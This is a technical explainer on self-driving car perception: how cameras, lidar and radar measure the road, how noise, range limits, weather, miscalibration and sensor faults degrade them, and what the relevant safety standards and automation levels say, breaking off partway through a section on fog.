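# Reliability of self-driving car perception under sensor error, limited range and sensor failure

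## How a self-driving car senses the road and what can go wrong

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake for part or all of a trip. The software works from measurements, most of them from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves). Perception is the task of working out from these measurements where the lane runs, what else is on the road and where all of it is heading.

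Every measurement is slightly off, every sensor has a limited range, and sometimes a sensor stops working or, worse, keeps running but gives bad readings. Mohan (2026) writes in *Perception Beyond the Visible* that robots in general infer the world from partial, noisy data, and that when the data are incomplete, their models are often overconfident as well as wrong.

### What each sensor measures

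A camera records light, including color, shape and texture, so only the camera can distinguish a red light from a green one. It depends on sunlight, street lamps or headlights, which is why cameras are sensitive to lighting, according to *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (2025). A single image also contains no distances, so software has to estimate them, for example from an object's apparent size or from a second camera.

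Lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. The distance to the object is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. An echo after 400 nanoseconds means an object is 60 meters away, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimeters. Pulses sent in many directions produce a set of 3D points called a point cloud. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates lidar's distance accuracy "very high", radar's "high" and the camera's "moderate". However, the points are unevenly spread, and a distant person may return only a few of them.

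Radar measures both distance and speed from radio echoes. It can measure speed because motion toward or away from the sensor shifts the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect). At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, a closing speed of 13 meters per second shifts it by about 6.7 kilohertz. Cameras and most lidars have to compare successive measurements to get speed. Radar also works well in rain, fog and snow, according to *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), but its resolution is low, and its sparse points give a poor outline of an object.

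Many developers therefore combine cameras, lidar and radar, though Tesla relies on cameras alone. Waymo (2024), the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on its sixth-generation system and gives their range as up to 500 meters.

### One pedestrian, from signal to brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical software as a chain of sensing, locating the car on a map, perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the curb 40 meters ahead of a car traveling at 13 meters per second (about 29 miles per hour).

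A pedestrian first appears in a self-driving car's data as a patch of pixels in a camera image, a small cluster of lidar points above the road surface, and a weak radar echo with a distance and a closing speed. A neural network turns some or all of this data into a detection consisting of a box in space, a class ("pedestrian") and a confidence score. Meanwhile, other software estimates the car's own position, so the box can be placed on the map next to the lane and the crosswalk.

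A single detection gives a person's position but not their walking speed. The tracking software matches it to the detections that follow and builds a track, a running estimate of where the person is and how they are moving. The track continues even if the detector misses the person for a frame or two.

Prediction then extends the track a few seconds ahead. Suppose the pedestrian is 3 meters from the strip of road the car will drive through, the strip is 2 meters wide, and the tracked walking speed is 1.4 meters per second. The pedestrian will be in the strip from about 2.1 to 3.6 seconds from now. The front of the car will arrive in 3.1 seconds, while the pedestrian is still there, so the planner has to choose a trajectory that slows or stops the car. The controller converts that trajectory into brake commands.

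If an error in the track puts the walking speed at 0.8 meters per second, the pedestrian is predicted to reach the strip after 3.75 seconds. A car five meters long will have just passed by then, so on these numbers alone it has no reason to brake. A sensible planner would still slow for someone that close to the lane, but how much it should slow depends on how wrong the speed might be. The later stages therefore need a realistic estimate of the error as well as the speed.

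### End-to-end networks blur the stages

Developers have been moving away from this chain of separate modules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Each module is trained for its own target, so a perception module may improve a detection score that has little to do with good driving, and each handover between modules discards information from the sensor data. In an end-to-end system, the whole path from sensor data to driving is trained together, so the error in the final driving output is used to adjust every layer, including those that process the raw images. Tesla made the change in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez.

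The term "end-to-end" covers more than systems that turn camera images directly into steering commands. Many of the systems that Guan and colleagues survey still produce objects, maps or occupancy grids as intermediate steps, but learn to do so in ways that serve the final plan. Waymo describes a hybrid of this kind in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned numerical descriptions, a second uses a vision-language model for unusual scenes, and a decoder turns both outputs into predictions and trajectories. Training signals pass back through all three parts. A separate layer checks each trajectory before the car drives it.

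Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end system is too opaque to trust without a driver. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as the companies taking the end-to-end approach, and adds that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favor Waymo. The two approaches may differ less than either side suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Wayve's diagram of its supposedly monolithic model includes a "safety expert sub-system".

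If the software produces a list of objects, an engineer can compare it with the scene to check whether the car detected a pedestrian. If it produces only a trajectory, the engineer may not be able to tell from the outside whether the car missed the pedestrian or detected them and made a bad decision. Neither design can recover what the sensors failed to pick up. "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much," Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios.

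### Random error, limits and faults

We can write a measurement as z = x + b + e, where x is the true value, b is a constant offset and e is a random error that varies between readings.

Every working sensor has **random error** (e), which can be reduced by averaging repeated readings. If single readings of the distance to a parked car are typically off by 10 centimeters and their errors are independent, the average of 25 readings is typically off by 2 centimeters, because averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of readings.

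A **limit** is something the sensor or its software cannot perceive even when working perfectly. For example, a pedestrian may be behind a van, beyond lidar range or in front of a low sun. Even with good sensor data, the network can fail to recognize a person carrying a mattress because its training data included nothing similar. More readings of the same kind don't help, since the information is missing from all of them. Some limits are temporary, such as when fog, glare or dirt reduces a sensor's performance without breaking any part of it. Engineers call this degradation.

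**A fault** is a defect in a sensor, its connection or its software. A dead camera is easy to detect because the images stop. If a minor knock turns a camera by one degree, its images stay sharp, but a pedestrian 40 meters away appears about 70 centimeters to one side of their true position. This error is the b in the equation. Averaging repeated measurements does not reduce it, so the software assigns more and more confidence to the wrong position.

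The car industry's two main safety standards in this area, both from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead camera or a software bug. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the system works as built but not well enough, or that its makers specified the wrong thing. It expressly excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. It also excludes cyberattacks, but includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

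The low sun and the mattress therefore fall under ISO 21448. Random error that is within the sensor's specification but large enough to cause a bad decision also fits most naturally there. Some cases fall under both standards. Mud on a lens is a degradation covered by ISO 21448, but if the mud stays there because the washer pump has failed, ISO 26262 also applies. ISO 26262, the older standard, is not enough on its own for automated driving, because a car can fail to detect someone even when every component is working correctly.

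ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are both under revision. The 2018 second edition of ISO 26262 remains current, and ISO confirmed its software part in 2024. ISO had a working draft of the next edition's vocabulary in March 2026, and the consultancy Omnex (2026) expects publication in the second quarter of 2028. ISO 21448 is still in its first edition, from June 2022. ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition in July 2026.

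### False positives and false negatives

Sensing problems, whatever their cause, reach the planner in a few forms. The software can report the wrong position or speed for an object, as in the pedestrian example. It can also report an object that is not there (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative).

The two pull against each other because the detector has to draw a line somewhere. It gives each candidate a score and reports those above a threshold. Suppose that clutter (reflections, spray, shadows) gets scores scattered around 0, real pedestrians get scores scattered around 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly:

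| Threshold | Pedestrians missed | Clutter reported as pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to separate the scores of pedestrians and clutter more widely, using a better sensor, a second kind of sensor or more measurements of the same object. If pedestrians scored around 4 instead of 2, a threshold of 2 would miss 2 percent of them and report 2 percent of the clutter as pedestrians. Those error rates would still be far too high for deciding when to brake, because a car evaluates a great many candidates every minute.

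A false negative can kill someone. Lowering the detection threshold makes false negatives less likely but false positives more likely. A car that brakes hard for nothing can cause a collision from behind, and one that keeps stopping is useless as transport. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives a mild example of a false positive. A driverless car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras and identifies an empty bag. The car detected a real object but wrongly treated it as an obstacle.

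### Who the backup is, and where the system may drive

The harm a sensing error does depends partly on who is supposed to catch it. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and two of them matter most here.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. The driver must watch the road the whole time rather than wait for an alert, as a user can at Level 3, where the system drives by itself but may ask a person to take over. Under SAE International's definition, a Level 2 feature can recognize and respond to only some events, and the driver has to deal with the rest.

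A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions. If something fails, it must bring the car to a stable stop (a minimal risk condition) without help, because anyone on board is only a passenger. A Level 2 car, by contrast, can use a warning light to alert its driver to a camera failure and rely on them to respond.

The levels describe the role a designer assigns, which may differ from what people do. Someone reading messages at the wheel of a Level 2 car is still the driver by definition. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the newest supervised systems, sometimes called "L2++", as able to drive an entire trip to a chosen destination while the human only monitors. This makes the monitoring harder to take seriously. Many buyers were confused well before these systems appeared. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 92 percent of European consumers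 believed they could already buy a self-driving car when no Level 3 car had reached the European market.

The "set conditions" are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather, light and other circumstances its makers designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Developers can use the domain to rule out conditions that exceed a known limit of the sensors, such as dense fog if the lidar cannot work reliably in it.

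SAE International expects Level 3 and Level 4 systems to monitor the limits of their operating domain and not operate outside them, whereas at Levels 1 and 2 it leaves the driver to judge whether using the system is appropriate. A Level 4 car that must stay out of dense fog therefore has to detect the fog, possibly with the same sensors that the fog is impairing.

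## Errors in cameras, lidar and radar

Fog impairs cameras and lidar far more than radar because they use much shorter wavelengths. Visible light has a wavelength of about 0.5 micrometers and many car lidars use infrared light of about 0.9 micrometers, while the waves of a 77-gigahertz radar are about 3.9 millimeters long. Fog droplets, at around 10 micrometers across, scatter light strongly but are too small to scatter much of a radar wave. Raindrops, at a millimeter or more, affect both light and radar waves. Radar's long waves also have disadvantages, because many walls reflect them like mirrors and an antenna small enough to fit behind a bumper cannot distinguish closely spaced directions.

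*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) sorts sensor errors by cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. The paper's software adds 94 kinds of error to recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The paper calls all of them "faults", including rain and glare. ISO 26262 defines the term more narrowly.

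### Cameras

Photons reach a camera at random, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by √N between exposures. A pixel showing a sunlit jacket might collect 10,000 photons, an error of 1 percent. On an unlit street it might collect 25, an error of 20 percent. The electronics that read out the pixel add an error (read noise) of perhaps 3 electrons, whatever the brightness. This is negligible in daylight, but in deep shadow, where a pixel collects only 4 photons, the two errors together come to about 90 percent of the signal.

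A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves across the image. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, tested a camera with 2,880 pixels across a 20-degree view. In an image from such a camera, a pedestrian crossing 40 meters ahead at 1.4 meters per second moves about 6 pixels during a 20-millisecond exposure, which does little harm. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, the whole scene blurs by 58 pixels, more than half the pedestrian's width.

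Bright light can also saturate a camera. Each pixel can hold only a certain number of electrons, and once it is full, its output stays at the maximum however much more light arrives. *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing* (2020) lists saturation as a weakness of cameras that lidar, radar and infrared sensors do not share to the same degree. A low sun saturates the pixels around it, and light scattering inside the lens spreads a bright haze over the rest of the image. A pedestrian in front of the sun may then produce no measurable contrast. A shorter exposure prevents some of the saturation but makes the dark parts of the scene hard to distinguish from noise. Many car cameras combine short and long exposures to cover a wider range of brightness, although a moving object can be in a different place in each.

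Water and dirt on the lens or its cover can spoil one patch of the image and leave the rest usable. A drop, for example, blurs a patch by bending the light that passes through it. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, therefore simulate local damage, such as mud and flare, separately from damage to the whole frame, such as low light. Partial damage is common in bad-weather recordings. Of the 58 sequences in the K-Radar dataset, 28 have partly obscured camera images and 9 have images in which snow, rain or fog hides every object, according to *RAF* (2026).

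Cameras measure distance only indirectly, even when the image is sharp. With two cameras, software measures how far an object shifts between the two images (the disparity, d) and calculates its distance as Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the spacing between the cameras. A small disparity error δd changes the calculated distance by about Z²δd/(fB), so the error grows with the square of the distance. With f = 2,000 pixels, B = 30 centimeters and a disparity error of a quarter of a pixel, the distance error is about 17 centimeters at 20 meters and 4.2 meters at 100 meters.

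With one camera, the software has to estimate distance from cues such as size. A child 1.2 meters tall at 40 meters takes up as much height in the image as a 1.7-meter adult at 57 meters, so the software could mistake one for the other. Another cue is where an object meets the road in the image, which depends on the camera's tilt. For a camera 1.5 meters above the road, an object 50 meters away meets the road 1.7 degrees below the horizon. If braking tips the nose down by 0.2 degrees and the software does not correct for it, the object appears to be almost 57 meters away. A neural network can learn to combine many such cues, but averaging over several frames will not necessarily remove these errors, because factors such as the child's height stay the same from frame to frame.

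### Lidar

A lidar's random range error comes mainly from timing. The single-photon lidar in *VisionSIM* (2026) sorts returning photons into time bins of 754 picoseconds, each equivalent to 11 centimeters of distance. Software can locate the center of the returning pulse to within less than one bin by combining many photons.

Very bright surfaces cause range-walk error, which averaging cannot remove. Each detector in this lidar misses any photon that arrives within about 11 nanoseconds of one it has registered. When a strong echo arrives, the detectors register its first photons and miss later ones, so the pulse seems to arrive early and the surface appears too close. In *Ghosts in the Point Clouds*, Gump, Henley and colleagues (2026) correct this error by estimating the echo's true brightness from the spread of photon arrival times, then using that brightness to estimate how far the echo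 has shifted.

The brightest echoes come from road signs, license plates and safety vests, which contain retroreflectors that send light straight back to its source. Some of this light bounces between the lens and the detectors and lands on the wrong pixels. The lidar then registers surfaces at the retroreflector's distance in directions where there are none, an effect called blooming. Gump and colleagues warn that an overhead highway sign could produce a phantom wall that makes a car brake, and that a stop sign could hide a child standing beneath it.

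Older spinning lidars largely avoided blooming by using separate optics and activating only a few detectors at a time. Newer solid-state lidars put an array of detectors behind one lens, which makes them smaller and cheaper but much more prone to blooming. Many standard public datasets were recorded with the older type, so an object detector can do well on them without being exposed to severe blooming.

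Other surfaces return too little light to the lidar. A matte surface scatters a laser pulse in many directions, so some of it reaches the sensor, but a mirror-like surface reflects it away at an equal angle, as *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) explains. Highly absorbent materials, glass and water can leave holes in the point cloud, according to *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*. Reflective surfaces can also create false points. If a pulse bounces off a shop window, hits a pedestrian and returns by the same route, the lidar places the pedestrian inside the shop. *Analyzing Infrastructure LiDAR Placement with Realistic LiDAR Simulation Library* (2022) models this by having half the beams that hit a glossy wall produce false points.

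Fog, dust, smoke, spray and snow, together known as obscurants, weaken the pulse on its way out and back. They also reflect some of it, and because this happens close to the sensor, even tiny droplets can return enough light to register as points. This adds false positives at the same time as it makes false negatives more likely. (The loss of range is a subject of its own, covered in the next section.)

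Spray can add many false points to lidar data. The SemanticSpray dataset, recorded behind and beside vehicles on a wet track, has about four spray points for every nine vehicle points, according to *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023). Snowflakes are easier to filter out because their echoes are very dim. *Generalizing Unsupervised Lidar Odometry Model from Normal to Snowy Weather Conditions* (2025) removes most of them with a brightness threshold, though such a threshold may also remove faint echoes from dark objects.

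Vehicle exhaust can also interfere with lidar. *All Weather Perception* (2016) describes a research car called Skynet whose lidar picked up strong echoes from exhaust and steam plumes that were barely visible to people or cameras. Snow swirling behind another car also shifted that car's track away from its true position. *Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2022) cites an experiment in which lidar recorded fewer points on a vehicle and more on its exhaust cloud as the temperature dropped.

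### Radar

Radar measures distance and speed precisely but direction only coarsely. Its distance resolution is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies it sweeps through, so a radar that sweeps through 1.5 gigahertz can distinguish objects 10 centimeters apart in distance. Its angular resolution is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, or about 1.9 degrees for a 12-centimeter antenna.

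The test car in *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021) had radars with a resolution of 1.8 degrees, or 3.1 meters at a distance of 100 meters. Two vehicles side by side at that distance can merge into one echo if they are traveling at the same speed. At 100 meters, the points from a lidar with a beam every 0.17 degrees are 30 centimeters apart. Coarse resolution also makes it hard to judge an object's size, as *A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring* (2026) reports for a roadside radar.

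#### Ghosts and interference

A surface acts as a mirror if its bumps are small compared with the wavelength. Plastered walls, parked cars and guard rails are all smooth enough to mirror 4-millimeter waves. Suppose a radar and a pedestrian are 20 meters apart, each 2 meters from a long wall. A wave that bounces off the wall on both the way out and the way back produces a ghost at the pedestrian's mirror image, 2 meters behind the wall and 20.4 meters from the radar. A wave that bounces off the wall only once produces a ghost at 20.2 meters. This ghost appears in the direction of whichever the wave hit last, the pedestrian or the wall.

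These ghosts move when the pedestrian moves, so they look much more like real road users than random clutter does. Kraus and colleagues recorded pedestrians and cyclists near reflective surfaces in 21 staged scenarios and labeled about a million radar points by hand, of which some 600,000 belonged to real objects and 100,000 to ghosts. Because they chose places with good reflectors, the share of ghosts on ordinary streets is probably lower. Reflections can also be useful, since a wave that passes under the car ahead can reveal another car hidden in front of it.

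Radars on other vehicles transmit in the same band and can interfere with a car's own radar. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) cites earlier work that concluded this interference was more likely to reduce a radar's sensitivity than to create false objects. Scholtes and Eckstein expect the problem to grow as more cars carry several radars each and spend longer near one another in cities.

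#### A stopped car or a bridge

Car radars have traditionally measured height poorly. At 150 meters, a bridge 5 meters above the road is less than 2 degrees above a radar in the bumper, so its echo can look as if it comes from the lane. Doppler measurements do not distinguish a bridge or a sign from a stopped car, because all three approach the radar at the speed it is moving. Software that ignores echoes from stationary objects avoids braking for bridges but also misses stopped cars.

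Scholtes and Eckstein report that the driver-assistance company comma.ai searched its driving data for wrongful emergency braking and found ten events, two of them triggered by overhead structures. *Height estimation for automotive MIMO radar with group-sparse reconstruction* (2019) describes the problem at distances of 50 to 200 meters, where a fast car has to decide whether to brake.

Radar can estimate an object's height from reflections off the road. *Experimental Evaluation of Radar Sensor Mounting Height* describes how the direct wave and the wave reflected off the road travel slightly different distances, so they alternately reinforce and cancel each other as the car approaches. The paths differ by about 2hH/R, where h is the height of the radar, H is the height of the object and R is the distance between them. For a radar half a meter above the road, the echo from a 5-meter-high bridge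 strengthens and weakens about four times as the car drives from 150 to 100 meters away. The echo from a car's rear, 0.7 meters up, completes less than one cycle over the same stretch.

*FMCW Radar Height Estimation of Moving Vehicles by Analyzing Multipath Reflections* (2023) found its method suitable in a field test with a reflector at heights of up to 2.5 meters. The car has to travel 50 meters before the method can estimate height, which takes 1.7 seconds at 30 meters per second. Newer "4D" radars measure the vertical angle directly, although antenna size still limits their resolution.

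### Errors between sensors

To combine data from several sensors, software has to know where each one points and exactly when it took each measurement. If a sensor's mounting is off by 0.5 degrees, an object 100 meters away appears 0.87 meters (100 × tan 0.5°) to the side of its true position. A car 1.8 meters wide in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane has 0.85 meters on each side, so this error would make it appear to be just over the lane line.

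A timing error of 50 milliseconds shifts the measured position of a stationary object by 1.5 meters when the car is traveling at 30 meters per second. The shift is mostly in distance rather than direction unless the car is turning. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second, the same timing error rotates the scene by 1 degree and moves an object 100 meters away sideways by 1.7 meters. Position errors caused by sensor mounting grow with the object's distance. Those caused by timing grow with speed and disappear when nothing moves, so a check on a parked car in a garage can miss a clock problem.

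A spinning lidar measures the points in a single scan at different times. At ten turns a second, a full turn takes 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 meters per second travels 3 meters. Software can correct the points for the car's own motion, but correcting for another vehicle's motion requires an estimate of that vehicle's speed.

A sensor's factory calibration may not last. *Bounded Graph Conditioning for LiDAR 3D Object Detection Under Sensor Degradation* lists vibration and heat among the causes of lidar misalignment, and Scholtes and Eckstein note that collisions can also misalign radar.

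In *SB-BEVFUSION*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) measured how misalignment affects BEVFusion, a well-known network that combines camera images and lidar points. On a standard detection score from 0 to 1, BEVFusion achieved 0.70 with clean data. Three increasing levels of simulated spatial misalignment reduced this to 0.58, 0.49 and 0.42, and three levels of timing misalignment reduced it to 0.63, 0.54 and 0.47. Without a camera, the network scored 0.54, so the two higher levels of spatial misalignment did more harm than losing the camera. The levels are artificial, so these scores do not establish how many degrees or milliseconds of misalignment a real car can tolerate.

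### Measurements in real and artificial weather

Smith and colleagues, from the UK's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office, ran the most thorough outdoor test so far. From January 2022 to March 2024, they aimed radars, lidars and cameras at fixed targets up to 250 meters away in an open field, with weather instruments at several points along the path. The site had 1,062 hours of rain and 206 hours of mist or fog with visibility below 1,000 meters. The paper analyzes a few of those days in detail.

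In rain that peaked at 112 millimeters per hour, with some hail, the radar echo from a target 175 meters away fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal power. The loss that day averaged 0.157 decibels for each millimeter per hour of rain. At that rate, rain of 10 millimeters per hour would remove about 30 percent of the echo's power, so radar deserves its reputation for working in rain except during a cloudburst.

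In fog, the radar echoes weakened through the morning even though visibility stayed about the same. Smith and colleagues attribute this to water collecting on the targets and the sensor. Drops on the camera's window during rain of less than 7 millimeters per hour sometimes reduced sharpness more than much heavier rain had earlier that day.

The lidar results were harder to interpret. The echoes dimmed in heavy rain and in fog, but the number of points on the target rose, possibly because a wet surface scatters light differently. No single weather measurement predicted how well all the sensors would work, and even with five raindrop counters on the site, the rain rate was uncertain by up to 20 millimeters per hour. The researchers conclude that a vehicle cannot rely on weather limits alone and must also assess how well its sensors are performing.

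In a test hall, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023, *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*) drove a car toward a radar, a lidar and a camera from 20 meters away. They used artificial rain of 16 and 98 millimeters per hour and fog with a visibility of about 8 meters. The number of lidar points on the ground fell from about 14,000 in dry conditions to 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. The radar detected the car in every condition but also detected raindrops up to 5 meters away in the lighter rain and 11 meters away in the heavier rain.

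The camera's object detector had trouble in fog except at short distances. It did far worse at night, often failing to detect the approaching car, although nearly half its training images showed night scenes. Both test conditions were severe, since only the car's own lights lit it at night and the thickest fog that Smith and colleagues analyzed had a visibility of 49 meters.

The hall results seem to contradict *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024), which models rain as weakening radar slightly more than lidar in relative terms. The results probably differ because the model covers signal loss along the path through the air. This loss is small over 20 meters, and the lidar in the hall was affected more by puddles that deflected its beams and by drops near the sensor.

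Artificial rain also doesn't match real rain well. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, report that settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimeters per hour on an outdoor track at CARISSMA, a German test center, produced 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 millimeters per hour. Nozzles also affect the size and spread of the drops. These differences may be why lidar studies disagree. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites a 45 percent loss of valid points at 45 millimeters per hour, but Xia and colleagues describe one test in which rain hardly affected the number of points and another in which the number fell, then partly recovered in the heaviest rain.

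*Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) tested five lidar detectors on two datasets recorded in real snowfall. In the snowier dataset, from Michigan, snowflakes made up between 0.69 and 28.34 percent of the points, and all five detectors found cars more accurately as the snow got heavier. The snowflakes themselves reduced accuracy, since removing them from the data improved it by a further 6.72 percent on average. Heavier snow helped because cars returned more points. The likely reason is that a coating of snow makes cars slightly larger and scatters light back from angles at which shiny paint reflects it away.

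The study covers only cars. Pedestrians, who are most at risk, are smaller and unlikely to carry a thick coat of snow, so the benefit may not extend to them. The result also casts doubt on simulations that add falling snow but leave the cars clean.

*A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) used a machine to reproduce the spray from a vehicle pulling in ahead. The spray degraded camera and lidar data but not radar data. One lidar lost 96 percent of its points because it had no rotating housing to throw the water off, so a thin film formed in front of its optics.

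### Which errors are shared

A second sensor is most useful when it is unaffected by whatever misleads the first. Sensors that rely on different physics can still be misled by the same object. For example, an overhead highway sign can cause blooming in a lidar and produce a radar return like that of a stopped vehicle, so both sensors may report an obstacle at the same distance.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Affected |
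|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Noise, motion blur | Little effect | Little effect | Camera |
| Low sun | Saturation, haze | Some added noise | Little effect | Camera, some lidar |
| Fog | Low contrast | Weak echoes, false points nearby | Little effect until water collects on surfaces | Camera and lidar |
| Very heavy rain | Blur, low contrast | Weak echoes, false points | Weak echoes, false points nearby | All three |
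| Spray or falling snow | Hidden objects | False points, hidden objects | Little effect | Camera and lidar |
| Exhaust or steam | Often barely visible | False points | Little effect | Mainly lidar |
| Water, ice or mud on the sensor | Blurred or blocked patches | Missing points | Weak echoes | All three |
| Matte black car | Low contrast at night | Few points | Little effect | Lidar, and camera at night |
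| Overhead metal sign | Little effect | Blooming | False obstacle | Lidar and radar |
| Bridge | Little effect | Little effect | False obstacle | Radar |
| Smooth wall or guard rail | Little effect | Little effect unless glossy | Ghosts | Mainly radar |
| Other vehicles' sensors | Rare pixel damage from lasers | False points | Lower sensitivity | Mainly lidar and radar |
| Shifted mounting | Wrong direction | Wrong direction | Wrong direction | Whichever sensor has moved |
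| Clock error | Wrong position when moving | Wrong position when moving | Wrong position when moving | One sensor, or all if they share a clock |

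## Detection range, visibility and stopping distance

A self-driving car can avoid an obstacle by braking only if it recognizes the obstacle from farther away than its stopping distance. Detection range depends on the sensor, the object, the air between them and anything blocking the view. Stopping distance depends on the road's grip, the system's reaction time and, above all, the car's speed, which the planner can choose.

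### How signals weaken with distance

Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, give the power of a returning lidar pulse as

P(R) = E × cηA/(2R²) × β × T(R)

where R is the distance, E is the energy of the pulse, c is the speed of light, η is the sensor's efficiency, A is the area of its receiving lens, β describes how well the surface reflects, and T(R) is the fraction of the light that survives the trip through the air and back.

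In clear air T is close to 1, so the echo weakens as 1/R². The beam is narrow enough that all of it hits a wall or a nearby car, so no light is lost to spreading on the way out. The surface scatters the light in many directions, and the share that reaches the lens shrinks with the square of the distance. Only part of the beam hits objects narrower than it, so their echoes weaken faster with distance. A beam that spreads by 0.1 degrees is 35 centimeters wide at 200 meters, wider than a leg or a signpost.

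Radar waves spread out on the way to an object and again on the way back, so a radar echo weakens as 1/R⁴, where R is the distance to the object. Doubling the distance reduces a radar echo to a sixteenth of its strength, compared with a quarter for a lidar echo. If a pedestrian reflects a tenth as much radar power as a car, a radar that can just detect the car at 250 meters can detect the pedestrian at 250 × 0.1^(1/4), or about 140 meters.

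Eye-safety rules limit laser power, so lidar makers can't keep extending range with a stronger laser. Li and colleagues describe the alternative of detecting weaker echoes with a threshold that adapts to the background noise. Lowering the threshold extends the range but also produces more false positives.

In clear air, a distant jacket looks as bright to a camera as a near one, but it covers fewer pixels. A camera with 3,840 pixels across a 120-degree view has 32 pixels per degree on average. A pedestrian half a meter wide and 200 meters away spans 0.14 degrees, or 4.6 pixels. If the lens keeps straight lines straight, more of the pixels cover the edges of the view, and a pedestrian in the center spans only 2.8. The 20-degree camera that Smith and colleagues tested would cover the same person with about 21 pixels but would miss everything to the sides. Cars therefore often carry both a wide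 camera and a narrow one facing forward.

### Advertised range and useful range

Li and colleagues tested a Velodyne UltraPuck, a spinning lidar that many developers have used. Its maker rated it at 200 meters for a surface that reflects 80 percent of the light, about as much as white paint. If echo strength limits the range, the range is proportional to the square root of reflectivity. The same lidar would detect a surface that reflects 10 percent, such as dark clothing, at 200 × √(10/80), or about 71 meters. At 5 percent, the range would be 50 meters.

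Most objects a car needs to detect reflect relatively little of a lidar's light. On the UltraPuck lidar's reflectivity scale, where ordinary surfaces score from 0 to 100, a dummy pedestrian and a car's bodywork both scored between 0 and 35. License plates and traffic signs scored above 100 because they are retroreflectors, and a lidar can detect them from much farther away than the car or post they are attached to.

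Lidar range ratings are hard to compare unless the maker gives the reflectivity of the target surface. Hesai, a Chinese lidar maker, rates its AT128 at 200 meters for a 10 percent surface. If range scales with the square root of reflectivity, this corresponds to more than 560 meters for an 80 percent surface. Two lidars rated at 200 meters can therefore differ almost threefold in range on the same surface if one is rated for 10 percent reflectivity and the other for 80 percent.

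Detecting something is also easier than recognizing it. The UltraPuck's laser lines are at best 0.33 degrees apart vertically, and at ten turns a second its points are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally. A pedestrian 1.7 meters tall and half a meter wide therefore gets about 17 points at 50 meters, about four at 100 meters, and about one at the full rated range of 200 meters. A single point may show that something is there, but it isn't enough for the software to tell a person from a post.

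*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) shows that distant vehicles can return too few lidar points to be labeled, even in a simulation with clear air and a defect-free sensor. Its large set of artificial driving scenes uses a simulated lidar with 64 laser lines and a range of 120 meters, and a vehicle is labeled only if at least five lidar points fall on it. The labels include at least 99 percent of the vehicles within about 40 meters but only 87.8 percent overall, and nearly all the missing vehicles were distant ones with too few points. Pedestrians, which the dataset leaves out, would drop below five points at shorter distances.

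### Fog

Light loses a fixed fraction of its intensity for every meter it travels through fog. The fraction left after a distance R is exp(−aR), where a is the extinction coefficient, a measure of how thick the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility, V, as the distance at which an object keeps only 5 percent of its contrast. Setting exp(−aV) = 0.05 gives V = ln(20)/a, or about 3/a. Panwar and colleagues used coefficients of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 per meter, which correspond to visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 meters.

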